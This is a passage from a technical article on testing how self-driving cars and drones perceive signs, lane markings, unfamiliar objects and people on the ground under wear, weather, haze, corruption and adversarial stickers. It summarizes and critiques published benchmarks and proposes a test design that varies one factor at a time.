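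Zhao and colleagues compared 19 models from three families. Ten are conventional image classifiers trained on labelled images. Five first learned from unlabelled images, for example by filling in hidden parts of a picture. Four are vision-language models, which learned from images paired with text. All of them then received further training on TS-1M. Besides the overall score, there are four special tests:

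- **Other countries and datasets.** For each of ten datasets, the researchers retrained every model without that dataset and, in nine cases, without any other images from the same region. The tenth dataset is international, so they left out only the dataset itself.
- **Rare classes.** One version of this test uses classes with fewer than 40 test images, another those with fewer than 50.
- **Small signs.** These are crops below 30 × 30 pixels.
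- **Text descriptions.** Vision-language models receive a description of the scene or the traffic rule along with the name of each class.

These are the percentages of signs that seven of the models named correctly in the overall test and the first three special tests, with rare classes limited to those under 40 images:

| | Family | Overall | Held-out datasets | Rare classes | Small signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
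| ResNet50 | Conventional | 92.6 | 89.0 | 83.8 | 87.7 |
| MobileNetV3 | Conventional | 92.7 | 89.0 | 80.9 | 87.9 |
| ConvNeXt | Conventional | 94.3 | 91.4 | 87.8 | 90.9 |
| MAE | Unlabelled images first | 91.6 | 87.6 | 81.3 | 83.3 |
| SimMIM | Unlabelled images first | 94.0 | 90.8 | 87.1 | 90.0 |
| CLIP | Vision-language | 95.3 | 93.5 | 92.9 | 93.1 |
| LLaVA | Vision-language | 94.1 | 90.4 | 86.6 | 89.3 |

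ResNet50 and MobileNetV3 are practically tied overall, but MobileNetV3 is 3 points worse on rare classes. CLIP leads in every column, and its lead over ResNet50 grows from 2.7 points overall to 9.1 on rare classes. Zhao and colleagues suggest that learning from text helps, but they say the models also differ in design and earlier training, so the comparison can't establish the cause. CLIP may also have seen signs from the held-out countries during its original training on web images, which the researchers did not control.

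With German signs held out of training, the best model scored 95.0% on GTSRB and made about nine times as many errors as the 2011 winner. The comparison is loose because the newer models choose among 454 classes instead of 43, but it gives some idea of how much of the old score depended on training with German signs.

ResNet50 correctly named 92.6% of signs in a Chinese dataset after training without Chinese signs. A conventional classifier can't learn a class without examples, so at least 92.6% of those test images must belong to classes that also appear in the training data. The held-out test therefore mostly measures whether a model recognizes a familiar sign in a foreign style, rather than how it responds to a sign whose meaning is new.

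The rare classes aren't very rare either. All classes have the same ratio of training to test images, so a class with 40 test images has nearly 180 training images, counting altered copies. A temporary sign that a developer has photographed only three times would be a harder case.

The small signs, by contrast, are ordinary. In the nuScenes front camera, a 60-centimetre sign spans 30 pixels at about 23 metres, which is less than the stopping distance from 30 mph on dry asphalt. On these crops, CLIP named 93.1% of signs correctly, but its F1 averaged over classes was 85.8%. Because that average weights every class equally, the gap suggests that many of the mistakes were on less common signs.

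Accuracy varied most in the text test. Without training on TS-1M, CLIP classified 6.6% of signs correctly when given only the class names, and 9.7% when also given the descriptions. After training with names alone, it reached 95.5% when tested with names, but only 67.4% when descriptions were added at testing. When the training also included the descriptions, accuracy was 95.8%. LLaVA did best with descriptions in both training and testing, at 97.0%, but it processed only 8 images a second on a powerful graphics card, against 294 for CLIP. The wording given to such a model is part of the system, so a tester should keep it fixed, along with the confidence threshold.

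Zhao and colleagues also drove a test vehicle with lidar and cameras along 1.4 km of university roads. A CLIP model identified the signs, LLaVA wrote out the rule each one expressed, and the software placed 34 signs on a 3D map. They present this as a case study in map-making. The sample is far too small to test reliability, because even if all 34 answers were correct, the true error rate could still be nearly 9%.

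### Worn, vandalized and hidden signs

The blur and colour changes in TS-1M's altered copies are poor substitutes for rust or peeling paint, which damage only parts of a sign. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) defines natural damage as the effects of sunlight, rain and dust, such as uneven fading, cracks, corrosion and dirt. It then generates pictures of signs, damaged in these ways, that cause classifiers to fail.

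To check that the damage looks natural, the researchers compared the generated signs with photographs of really damaged ones. They used a version of the Fréchet inception distance (FID), in which a neural network turns each picture into a list of numbers. With $\mu$ for the average list in each collection and $\Sigma$ for how the numbers vary together,

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

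A lower FID means the two collections are more alike. The generated signs scored 25.5, compared with 89.3 for an older method that only changes colours. But FID compares whole collections, so a low score doesn't guarantee that every generated sign could occur on a road.

The larger limitation is that the method searches for failures, so, like the worst-case lidar tests, it doesn't show how often they occur by chance. To estimate that, a tester needs a representative sample of worn signs from the roads where the vehicle will operate. The generated pictures are more useful for finding which kinds of damage deserve attention.

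Vassilev and colleagues studied hidden and vandalized signs together with distance and weather. In their simulated stop-sign scenario, five general-purpose detectors process each frame. The researchers set any confidence below 0.20 to zero, then compute the mean and standard deviation of the five confidences. A large standard deviation means that the detectors disagree. For confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.15, the last becomes zero, so the mean is 0.60 and the standard deviation is 0.32.

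The car passes the test if the mean reaches a chosen threshold while the car is still further from the sign than its stopping distance. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the mean first reaches it 40 metres from the sign. At 30 mph, the car passes the test on dry asphalt, where it needs 26 metres to stop, but fails on wet asphalt, where it needs 51.

Fog and low sun had the greatest effect. Covering part of the sign made detectors disagree more, and performance fell when covered or altered signs coincided with bad weather. All of these effects grew with distance. Recordings from a real test vehicle supported the findings qualitatively.

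Disagreement among the five detectors is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, because all five learned from the same collection of everyday photographs and may make the same mistakes. A car that uses only one detector gets no benefit from the other four, and the mean across all five can look acceptable even when that detector has missed the sign.

### From laboratory attacks to commercial cars

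Security researchers have printed stickers and posters that make a detector miss a real traffic sign or report a false one. Some of these patterns also worked on detectors other than the one they were designed for. Most of the detectors tested were academic models, but Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published attacks on four car models from leading US brands, which they did not identify. They estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023.

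Researchers tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs from cars, using 30 combinations of sign, attack, source model and car. Twenty-eight combinations had no effect and two worked every time, for an overall success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Poor replication probably doesn't explain the difference, because the team's versions of the attacks worked about as well as the originals or better on the academic models. Because two combinations always succeeded, the low average doesn't mean the cars were safe from such attacks.

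Wang and colleagues think a memory in the cars' software is one major reason. Once the software detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and position until the car has passed it. An attack that hides a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, while an attack that creates a false sign needs to succeed only once.

A simplified version of their argument assumes that there are *n* such moments and that the attack succeeds at each one independently with probability *p*:

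$$P(\text{sign stays hidden}) = p^n, \qquad P(\text{false sign appears}) = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

Over 20 moments in a vehicle's approach, an attack that hides the sign in 90% of images keeps it hidden the whole time in only 12% of approaches. An attack that creates a false sign in 10% of images succeeds at least once in 88% of approaches. Under Wang and colleagues' more detailed measures, some hiding attacks with reported success rates of about 50% to 90% had rates of 6.6% or less.

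The same reasoning applies to ordinary mistakes. A car that remembers its earlier readings of a sign can make up for scattered misses, but it can also keep a single wrong reading. Memory helps less with a rusty sign, which looks much the same in every frame. Testers should therefore score the car's whole approach to a sign as well as single images, counting how often it reads the sign in time and how often it stores a wrong reading.

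### Lines that aren't lane markings

Lane detectors can also mistake the many other lines on roads for lane markings. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, built a test called LanEvil++ from 14 such disturbances, each at five severities. They chose the disturbances based on US and British crash statistics, how often each one appears in driving datasets, and failures of an open-source driving system.

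The researchers built 94 road scenes in CARLA and changed one thing at a time. They added cracks, repairs, tyre marks, guard rails or traffic, wetted the road, or changed the height and brightness of the sun so that fences, railings and overhead wires cast long shadows. Railings are especially difficult because sunlight passing through them can form bright stripes that resemble painted lines. A simulated car then drove through the original and altered scenes and recorded them. The dataset has 40,000 clean images for training and 50,292 images of original and altered scenes for testing.

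A lane point counts as correct if it lies within 20 pixels of the true position, and accuracy is the share of correct points. A whole lane counts as found only if more than 85% of its points are correct, and F1 is then computed over lanes. Averaged over seven lane detectors, these were the losses in percentage points:

| | Disturbances | Loss in accuracy | Loss in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road damage | Cracks, repairs, tyre marks, guard rails | 2.6 | 3.9 |
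| Traffic | Pedestrians, vehicles, bicycles | 3.0 | 7.2 |
| Shadow | Streetlights, fences, railings, wires | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| Reflection | Sunlight, streetlights, vehicles | 6.9 | 13.4 |

Shadows, which Zhang and colleagues call the most disruptive, lowered accuracy the most, but reflections lowered F1 slightly more. F1 falls further than accuracy in every row because of the 85% rule. If a shadow moves a fifth of a lane's points out of place, accuracy for that lane drops by 20 percentage points and the lane no longer counts as found.

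Accuracy fell by an average of 5.3 points and F1 by 10.5. The losses were 2.5 and 6.9 points at severity 1, and 19.1 and 33.9 at severity 5. These figures imply that mild disturbances dominate the average. With equal weight on all five levels, the average loss in accuracy would be 5.8 points, more than the actual 5.3, even if levels 2 to 4 did no more harm than level 1.

A smaller loss again didn't always mean a more accurate detector. SCNN lost the least accuracy, 4.1 points, but ended at 65.3%, while LaneFormer lost 5.3 points and ended at 84.7%. Zhang and colleagues also tested four driving models that give written answers to questions about a scene. Shadows affected these models least, but their scores rate the text of the answers, so the scores can't be compared with errors in lane position.

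The results apply to real roads only to the extent that the simulation is realistic. A detector trained only on LanEvil++ reached an F1 of 91.6% on TuSimple, a set of real motorway images, compared with 96.8% for the same design trained on TuSimple itself. The simulated lanes therefore seem realistic enough to learn from, but this doesn't establish that a simulated shadow impairs detection as much as a real one.

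In the study's closest test to real driving, researchers ran small robots on a model road, using lamps to make shadows and textured patches to imitate damage. One robot completed 32 of 40 runs without these disturbances and 9 of 40 with them. It moved at 0.2 metres per second and used the position of the lane centre to choose between left, right and straight ahead every half second. A car has a better controller and more sensors, so the result mainly confirms that physical shadows and patches can mislead this kind of lane detector too.

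### Objects without a class

Signs and lanes at least have names in the training data. A sofa on a motorway usually doesn't. Most classifiers turn a score $z_k$ for each class into a probability with

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}},$$

and these probabilities add up to one over the *K* classes on the list. A detector's list normally includes "background" as well, so it must either give the sofa a wrong name or treat it as nothing.

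The usual scoring makes this worse. If the dataset has no label for sofas, a detector that labels a sofa in the road as a car is penalized for a false alarm, even though braking would be right, while a detector that ignores the sofa loses no points. A detector can therefore score perfectly on the ten classes of nuScenes and still miss every other kind of object on the road.

In 2022, Kaican Li and colleagues released CODA, a set of 1,500 real driving scenes chosen for their unusual objects from the KITTI, nuScenes and ONCE datasets. A program looked for clusters of lidar points that didn't match any common class, and people checked and labelled the results. The scenes contain about four unusual objects each, from more than 30 categories.

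The main score is average recall, the share of these objects that a detector finds, averaged over several IoU limits. A tester can compute it without regard to class, so that a sofa labelled "car" still counts as found. Standard detectors trained on large driving datasets reached no more than 12.8%. Part of that low figure may come from loose boxes, which fail the stricter limits even when they roughly locate an object. Testers also need to count false alarms on ordinary roads, because a detector could achieve high recall by drawing boxes everywhere. CODA's candidate objects came from lidar detections, so the dataset probably has too few of the objects that lidar tends to miss, such as flat pieces of metal.

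SegmentMeIfYouCan, which Robin Chan and colleagues published in 2021, has software score how unfamiliar each pixel is instead of drawing boxes around objects. One part has 100 test images with unfamiliar things anywhere in the scene, such as animals or unusual vehicles. The other has 327 test images and considers only obstacles on the road ahead. The organizers keep the test labels secret so that nobody can tune a model to them.

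One of the measures, FPR95, is the share of ordinary pixels that the software flags by mistake when its threshold is set to find 95% of the unfamiliar pixels. Even an FPR95 of 5% means about 46,000 wrongly flagged pixels in an image of 1,280 × 720 pixels. Testers also choose the threshold using the test labels, so a safety claim would need the false-positive rate at a threshold fixed before the test.

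Pixel scores also give more weight to large objects. If an image contains a cow covering 50,000 pixels and three bottles covering 200 each, software that finds only the cow has found 98.8% of the unfamiliar pixels but only one of the four objects. The benchmark therefore also groups neighbouring pixels into objects, measures their overlap with the labelled objects, and computes an F1 score over objects.

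Open-vocabulary models make the list of objects to detect easier to extend, because they compare parts of an image with any words the user supplies. A developer can add "sofa" without training a new model. GLIP and Grounding DINO, two of the detectors in the Virginia rain tests, work this way. But the developer must still add the word before the car meets the object. A model may also fail to recognize something it has a word for. In the TS-1M tests, CLIP got 6.6% of signs right from their names alone.

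To test such a model fairly, the tester has to fix the word list before looking at the test objects. A car can't know in advance which objects it will meet, so adding "sofa" because the test set contains sofas makes the test unrealistic. General words such as "obstacle" are fairer, provided the tester also counts how often the model wrongly applies them to shadows and manhole covers. Scoring the detection of free space directly also helps, because a car can stop for a sofa without identifying it if the software reports that part of the lane as occupied.

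### Varying one thing at a time, then two

A fixed dataset mixes these causes. If a detector misses a worn Polish sign behind a branch at 60 metres, nobody can tell which of the four caused the miss. The following procedure separates them for signs, and it works for lane markings and unfamiliar objects with small changes.

1. **Choose a baseline.** Take a common sign from the main country of operation, new, fully visible and 25 metres away in daylight. Freeze the threshold, and score single images and whole approaches.
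2. **Choose the steps.** For sign type, include a common sign, a rare one and a pair that differ in one digit. For country, keep the meaning and change the design. Take wear from photographs of really worn signs, sorted by how much of the surface has faded or gone. Record distance in metres and in pixels. For occlusion, record which part is hidden as well as how much, since losing the first digit of a speed limit matters more than losing the rim.
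3. **Change one factor and hold the other four at the baseline.** With four levels per factor, including the baseline, this takes 16 conditions.
4. **Change two factors together.** If $D_a$ and $D_b$ are the losses from each factor alone and $D_{ab}$ is the loss from both, the extra harm is

$$I_{ab} = D_{ab} - D_a - D_b.$$

Suppose recall is 96% at the baseline, 90% at 50 metres and 88% with half the sign hidden, but 62% under both conditions. If the two effects simply added together, recall would fall by 6 + 8 = 14 points. It falls by 34, so the other 20 points come from the interaction between distance and occlusion. This is plausible because hiding half of a sign only 14 pixels wide leaves very little to read.

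Two disturbances together can reduce accuracy by much less than the sum of their separate effects. Zhang and colleagues tested the lane detector GANet on six pairs of disturbances, with 100 images for each pair. Road damage and traffic together lowered its accuracy by 8.6 points, close to the sum of 8.2 from the main test. Shadow and reflection together lowered it by 9.2 points, far below the sum of 19.6 and slightly less than reflection alone. The pairs used different images from the main test, so these comparisons are rough, but they show that testers can't rely on adding single results to estimate the effect of a pair.

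Testing every pair of non-baseline levels takes another 90 conditions, and testing every combination of all five factors would take 1,024. At 300 encounters each, the pairs alone need 27,000 encounters, which is realistic only in simulation or with altered images. A smaller test to start with uses 16 combinations, in which every level of each factor meets every level of every other factor once. Because several factors change at the same time, a poor result shows only that something in that combination is wrong. The tester then isolates the worst pairs and repeats those with real signs, at real distances, on a closed road.

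## Testing how drones detect and track things on the ground

A drone searching for a missing hiker has to find a person who may be only a dozen pixels wide, from above and at a changing height. Driving datasets can't test this because their cameras sit a metre or two above the road. Drone developers therefore use separate datasets and, more recently, separate corruption benchmarks.

### The standard datasets

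VisDrone and UAVDT are two commonly used datasets. *HazyDet* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists about 10,000 images with 343,000 labelled objects for VisDrone, and 37,000 images with 842,000 objects for UAVDT. That averages 34 objects per image in VisDrone and 23 in UAVDT. UAVDT's size is misleading because its images come from just 100 videos of city traffic. VisDrone covers a wider range of heights, camera angles and weather.

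Feng and colleagues say both datasets were collected mostly in clear weather. VisDrone includes some rain and night scenes, but a tester has to pick them out and score them separately.

### Small objects and changing height

Height affects the score even when the detector's error in pixels stays the same. Take the camera from the first section, 4,000 pixels wide with an 80-degree view, pointing straight down at a person half a metre wide. Suppose the detector draws a box of the right size but two pixels too far to one side:

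| Height | Width in full image | IoU | Width after shrinking to 1,280 pixels | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 48 pixels | 0.92 | 15 pixels | 0.77 |
| 50 m | 24 pixels | 0.85 | 8 pixels | 0.58 |
| 100 m | 12 pixels | 0.71 | 4 pixels | 0.31 |
| 200 m | 6 pixels | 0.50 | 2 pixels | 0 |

If the software shrinks the image first and a correct detection requires an IoU of 0.5, a predicted box that is two pixels off counts as correct at 50 metres but as a miss plus a false alarm at 100 metres. A two-pixel error in the label has the same effect, so even a perfect detector can lose points on very small objects.

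Scores drop further on benchmarks that average AP over stricter IoU limits. On unaltered photographs from HERIDAL, a search-and-rescue dataset, Vinaykumar and Kamasani measured an AP of 80.3% for the detector YOLOv11 at an IoU of 0.5, but 51.0% averaged over limits from 0.5 to 0.95. The lenient limit better suits a rescue team that needs to know roughly where the person is, while a drone that has to land beside the person needs the tighter box.

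Cutting the image into overlapping tiles and running the detector on each one avoids shrinking the image. Vinaykumar and Kamasani split each 4,000-by-3,000-pixel HERIDAL photograph into 20 tiles. This keeps people at their full size in pixels, but the drone's computer has to process 20 images instead of one. The test should therefore tile or shrink images the same way the drone will in flight.

### Haze, simulated and real

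A distant object looks smaller and has more haze in front of it, so the two effects are hard to separate. Feng and colleagues built HazyDet to study detection under both effects. It has 11,000 clear drone images with simulated haze added and 600 images taken in real fog over cities, countryside and coast, with 383,000 labelled objects in all. The labels cover only cars, trucks and buses, so HazyDet doesn't test how well a drone finds people in fog.

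The haze simulation uses the same distance-based formula as for driving images. Feng and colleagues used software to estimate the distance to every pixel from a single image. They chose the software partly by asking 280 people which results looked most realistic. They drew the haze density β at random for each image, centred on 0.045. If that value is per metre, visibility is about 67 metres, and a drone 100 metres up would receive about 1% of the light from the ground. Either the simulated drones fly low or the software underestimates the distances, so testers can't treat these haze levels as measured visibility.

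Most detectors in the study trained first on simulated haze and then on 400 of the real fog images. These are some of the mAPs:

| | Simulated haze | Real fog |
|---|---|---|
| DeCoDet, Feng and colleagues' own design | 52.0 | 38.7 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 51.6 | 37.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | 48.7 | 33.4 |
| TogetherNet, designed for fog, with its own training method | 44.6 | 25.2 |
| YOLOX | 42.3 | 35.4 |
| Faster R-CNN, trained on clear images only | 39.5 | 21.5 |

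Every detector scored lower in real fog than in simulated haze, even though fewer of the objects in the real test images are very small (43% compared with 62%). The two sets of images also differ in location and resolution, so unrealistic haze may explain only part of the gap.

The detectors' ranking in simulated haze matched their ranking in real fog more closely than their scores did. Across all 20 detectors, the rank correlation between simulated and real results is about 0.90, with some exceptions. For example, YOLOX trails Faster R-CNN by 6 points in simulated haze but leads it by 2 in real fog. The correlation supports using simulated haze to choose between designs, but most of these detectors had also trained on real fog from the same collection, so it doesn't show that a detector without such training would keep its rank.

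Training on real images made a large difference. One detector, VFNet, scored 35.6 in real fog with the two-stage training and 25.6 without it. But developers often have no labelled images of the fog their drones will meet, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Teaching in adverse scenes*, and they propose a way to train on unlabelled ones. DeCoDet's lead is less certain. It beats Cascade R-CNN by 1.5 points on only 200 real images, and a second table in the DeCoDet paper lists the full design at 38.0 instead of 38.7.

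Removing haze from images before detection helped less than training the detector on haze. Feng and colleagues ran images through nine dehazing programs before passing them to the Faster R-CNN trained only on clear images. The best program raised the detector's score in real fog by 2.7 points, to 24.2. Another raised the score by 4.5 points in simulated haze but lowered it by 0.9 in real fog. The program that restored the simulated images most accurately had a PSNR of 21.3 decibels, while the one that helped detection most had a PSNR of only 16.2. An image that looks clearer to people is therefore weak evidence that the drone will detect more.

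### Noise, blur and clouds from high above

*On the Robustness of Object Detection Models on Aerial Images* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2023) introduces DOTA-C, a corrupted version of the test images in DOTA. DOTA is a dataset of overhead images with 15 classes of object, including ships, planes, bridges and vehicles. A ship seen from above can point in any direction, so the detectors have to draw rotated boxes. To make DOTA-C, the researchers applied 19 corruptions from the ImageNet-C family, each at five severities, to the 937 test images.

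Eleven detectors scored 68.4% to 76.7% average precision (AP) on the clean images and kept an average of 52% to 60% of that score across the corruptions. Random noise was the most damaging group of corruptions, leaving about 27% to 35% of the clean score, while weather effects left 62% to 73%. The worst single corruption was zoom blur, which imitates a camera moving quickly towards the scene.

A more useful comparison changed only the part of the detector that extracts features from the image. The detector, RoI Transformer, scored 76.1% on clean images and 39.9% on corrupted ones with ResNet50, a common older network. With ConvNeXt-T, a newer network of similar size, it scored 75.0% and 47.8%. Choosing by the clean score would have meant picking the network that scored about 8 points lower on corrupted images. ConvNeXt-T's advantage may come partly from earlier training, because ConvNeXt's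 developers used more heavily altered images than ResNet's did.

He and colleagues made a separate test for clouds, DOTA-Cloudy. They cut 30 cloudy scenes from 10 satellite images, used a brightness threshold to separate the clouds from the darker ground, and blended the clouds into clear DOTA images so that thicker cloud hides more of the ground. Detectors kept 79% to 86% of their score on the clear images, largely because clouds cover only part of an image and objects elsewhere stay visible. The test has only one severity level because it uses the clouds as the satellite recorded them.

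Cloud cover matters for satellites and high-flying aircraft, but a drone at 100 metres is usually below the clouds. The noise and blur results are more relevant to that drone, provided the tester repeats the tests on images taken from the drone's height.

### Following one target

Tracking tests add time. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of UAV Tracking Against Common Corruptions*, built UAV-C from 193 drone videos. The tracker receives the correct box around a target in the opening frame and has to follow that target to the end. The 18 corruptions fall into four groups:

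- **Weather:** fog, rain, snow, frost and spatter on the lens.
- **Sensor:** four kinds of noise, and low contrast.
- **Blur:** defocus, motion, zoom and Gaussian blur.
- **Composite:** rain with defocus, rain with noise, defocus with noise, and all three together.

Each of the eighteen corruptions has three levels, which would give 54 altered versions of each video. Liu and colleagues count 51 and don't explain the difference. Their count gives 9,843 altered videos, or just over 10,000 with the originals.

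The main score, called success, is the share of frames in which the overlap exceeds a limit, averaged over all limits from 0 to 1. Mathematically, this equals the mean IoU over the video:

$$S = \int_0^1 \Pr(\text{IoU} > u)\,du = \overline{\text{IoU}}$$

If a tracker follows a person with an IoU of 0.8 for half the video and then loses her, its average IoU is 0.4. A tracker that keeps a loose box around her for the whole video can get the same average. The second tracker is far better for a search drone, so a tester should also report how long each tracker kept its target.

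Liu and colleagues tested 12 trackers. The best on clean video, OSTrack, fell from 69.3% to 56.0% on average, and SiamAPN++ fell from 57.9% to 40.5%. Across all trackers, rain lowered success by only 3.3% relative to clean video, while fog lowered it by 18.4% and Gaussian noise by 20.3%. The composites did more harm than the separate losses would suggest:

| | Sum of the separate relative drops | Relative drop together |
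|---|---|---|
| Rain and defocus | 17.1% | 19.1% |
| Defocus and noise | 34.1% | 36.3% |
| Rain and noise | 23.6% | 39.1% |
| All three | 37.4% | 51.3% |

Rain alone appears to do little harm, but adding it to noise nearly doubles the loss from noise. A tester who tried each corruption only on its own would have dropped rain from the list. This comparison assumes that the combined tests use the same corruption strengths as the single tests.

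Zoom blur again produced the largest relative drop, 68%, but part of this may come from the scoring. UAV-C zooms smoothly in and out during the video, which moves objects across the image. If the labels don't move with them, a tracker that stays on the target gets a low score. A second measure, which counts frames where the box's centre is close to the labelled centre, is consistent with this explanation. It fell less than success under the other 17 corruptions but more under zoom blur. Trackers that lost their targets could also produce this pattern, so the labels need checking before the whole drop is attributed to the trackers.

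Liu and colleagues credit OSTrack's robustness to its design, which uses only a transformer, a type of neural network that relates all parts of an image to one another. The evidence for this is weak, because ToMP, which mixes a transformer with an older kind of network, had a slightly smaller relative drop, and Aba-ViTrack, the other pure transformer, had a larger one. The benchmark also applies each corruption from the first frame to the last, so it doesn't test a common situation in flight, when a drone starts following someone in clear air and then enters fog.

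### Searching for people after a disaster

Vinaykumar and Kamasani designed AegisBench for agencies that use drones to look for missing people. The paper is an unreviewed preprint from a high school, so other groups should repeat its results before anyone relies on them. Repeating them is relatively easy because the authors released their code, their settings and the score for every condition, and the audit runs on one consumer graphics card.

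The two datasets are HERIDAL, with wilderness photographs from high up, and SARD, with frames from lower flights over actors playing lost or injured people. The test sets contain 337 and 1,097 people. Three detectors of different designs process each image in its original form and with nine corruptions at three severities. That gives 28 conditions for each detector and dataset, or 168 in total. These are the recalls in percent at severity 3, with frozen thresholds:

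| | Faster R-CNN, HERIDAL | RT-DETR, HERIDAL | YOLOv11, HERIDAL | Faster R-CNN, SARD | RT-DETR, SARD | YOLOv11, SARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 74.5 | 79.2 | 76.9 | 87.9 | 88.8 | 89.1 |
| Glare on water | 61.4 | 68.2 | 65.3 | 62.9 | 64.6 | 66.6 |
| Muddy water | 2.4 | 4.2 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 7.4 | 19.1 |
| Standing water | 32.6 | 47.2 | 39.8 | 48.9 | 45.9 | 49.5 |
| Smoke | 14.8 | 32.0 | 40.7 | 30.3 | 31.9 | 39.1 |
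| Firelight | 40.1 | 8.6 | 14.5 | 40.7 | 11.8 | 9.9 |
| Dust | 9.8 | 7.1 | 10.4 | 16.0 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| Rain | 0.3 | 0.3 | 5.6 | 77.8 | 84.0 | 85.5 |
| Motion blur | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 39.8 | 32.9 | 47.8 |
| Low light | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In the low-light test, severity 3 removes 4.5 stops of light (each stop halves it), leaving 4.5% of the original. At that level, none of the three detectors found anyone in either dataset. Lowering the detection threshold wouldn't have helped, since AP was 1% or less in every case. At severity 1, a loss of 1.6 stops, RT-DETR found nobody on HERIDAL. Faster R-CNN found 45% of people in the same images, so RT-DETR failed even though people were still visible in the data.

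The simulation darkens the picture and adds noise, but a real camera would respond to dusk by exposing for longer or amplifying the signal. The zero result therefore applies to badly underexposed images, and a drone with good automatic exposure might do better at the same hour. Vinaykumar and Kamasani also ran the YOLOv11 detector trained on SARD on 300 real night images from VisDrone, where it found 2 of 759 people. These images show lit city streets, while SARD shows actors in open terrain, so the detector may have failed partly because the scenes were unfamiliar. Running it on daytime images of similar streets would separate the effect of darkness from that of unfamiliar scenes, and Vinaykumar and Kamasani name this as the first check to add.

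They then retrained the SARD detectors with images darkened to severities 1 and 2. At severity 3, recall rose from zero to 12% for Faster R-CNN, 6% for RT-DETR and 19% for YOLOv11. On the real night images, the retrained YOLOv11 found 4 people instead of 2. Higher recall on images darkened this way is not evidence that a detector will do better at night.

At severity 3, simulated smoke and dust reduce image contrast to almost the same level (0.048 and 0.049, where lower means a flatter image). Yet YOLOv11 found 39.1% of the people on SARD in smoke and only 5.8% in dust. Dust hurt detection more than smoke in all 18 comparisons of detector, dataset and severity. The simulated dust is browner, patchier and grainier than the smoke, and the study doesn't separate the effects of these differences. Contrast alone is therefore a poor way to set severity, even between two conditions that look alike.

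Rain and blur nearly eliminated detection on HERIDAL but reduced it much less on SARD, probably because the program scales streaks and blur to the size of the frame. At severity 3, motion blur smears each point across 100 pixels on HERIDAL and 16 on SARD. Most people in both datasets are between 32 and 96 pixels, so the smear on HERIDAL is longer than most of the people. This result reflects the benchmark's settings and doesn't show that rain impairs detection more when a drone flies higher.

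Glare reduced recall comparatively little but gave the operator many more false alarms. On SARD, Faster R-CNN's false alarms rose from 33 to 655, and its precision fell from 97% to 51%. In most other conditions, the detectors missed people without any visible sign of failure, so an empty result could mean that nobody was there or that the detector had missed someone.

The authors also note that they didn't fit the severities to measurements from real floods, fires or storms, and that they applied one corruption at a time, though a flood at night combines several. They report that their copy of SARD is a re-export from another website, resized to 640 × 640 pixels, with 5,755 images where the original documentation lists 1,981. Spot checks of files that shared part of a name found different frames, not duplicates, but reproducing the SARD figures requires the same re-export.

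### Combining the views of several drones

Two drones can see behind an obstacle that blocks one drone's view, if their software can match the objects that appear in both views. *AirCopBench* (Zha, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests this with multimodal language models, which take in images and answer questions about them in words. The benchmark has more than 14,600 questions of 14 types, based on simulated and real images with degraded views. The questions cover the scene, the objects in it, the quality of what each drone perceives, and what the drones should do together.

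The best of the 40 models tested trailed humans by 24.38% on average, and models that did well on one type of question could do badly on another. The first version of the paper appeared in November 2025, so these results don't cover models released since then. Newer models would have to be tested on the same questions to show whether the gap has closed.

The scores also don't measure detection alone, because a wrong answer may come from missing an object, matching it to the wrong one in the other view, or reasoning badly about both. *AirGroundBench* (2026) makes the related criticism that existing benchmarks rarely isolate whether a model keeps the geometry consistent between views. Datasets with labelled positions are better suited to testing drones that exchange sensor data to detect and locate objects. *UAVs Meet Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists several that combine views from the air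 and the ground, including VVSim, which has about 61,000 labelled frames and five kinds of weather.

### What to vary in a drone test

Height and camera angle together set the distance to the target, and distance sets both its size in pixels and the amount of haze in between. If the camera points at an angle θ below the horizon from height *h*, the distance *d* and the width *n* in pixels of an object *w* metres wide are

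$$d = \frac{h}{\sin\theta}, \qquad n = \frac{F\,w}{d},$$

where *F* is the focal length in pixels, about 2,380 for the camera used above. With a visibility of 500 metres, a person half a metre wide in the centre of the picture looks like this:

| Height | Camera angle | Distance | Width | Share of light that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | Straight down | 50 m | 24 pixels | 74% |
| 50 m | 30° below the horizon | 100 m | 12 pixels | 55% |
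| 100 m | Straight down | 100 m | 12 pixels | 55% |
| 100 m | 30° below the horizon | 200 m | 6 pixels | 30% |

The two middle rows have the same width and haze, so a difference in recall between them comes mainly from the view. One shows a standing person from the side, and the other shows her head and shoulders. To separate the effect of size from that of haze, the tester can shrink an image taken at 50 metres to half its width. The person is then 12 pixels wide, as she would be at 100 metres, but without the additional haze.

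Blur should be measured relative to the size of the target, not the frame. A drone flying at 10 metres per second moves 10 centimetres during an exposure of a hundredth of a second, which blurs a person 50 centimetres wide by a fifth of their width at any altitude. If the camera turns at 10 degrees per second, the same exposure smears the image by about 4 pixels at any altitude. That is 17% of the width of a person who spans 24 pixels, and 35% for one who spans 12.

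Testing the effect of low light requires a real camera with its normal automatic exposure, because the camera can blur the image by lengthening the exposure. To make up for a 4.5-stop drop in light, it might go from 1/1,000 to 1/45 of a second, and the drone's forward motion would then blur a person by 22 centimetres instead of 1. The tester should record the light at ground level and the exposure and amplification for each image.

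In a practical test, testers place volunteers at surveyed positions and repeat the same flight as evening falls, then again on hazy days with a visibility meter on site. As in the sign tests, they change one factor at a time from a daylight baseline before combining two. They start with distance and haze, and with low light and speed, because the drone will often encounter both factors in each pair at once. Volunteers also need to change their clothes, posture and surroundings between flights.

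## Testing how drones detect obstacles and other aircraft

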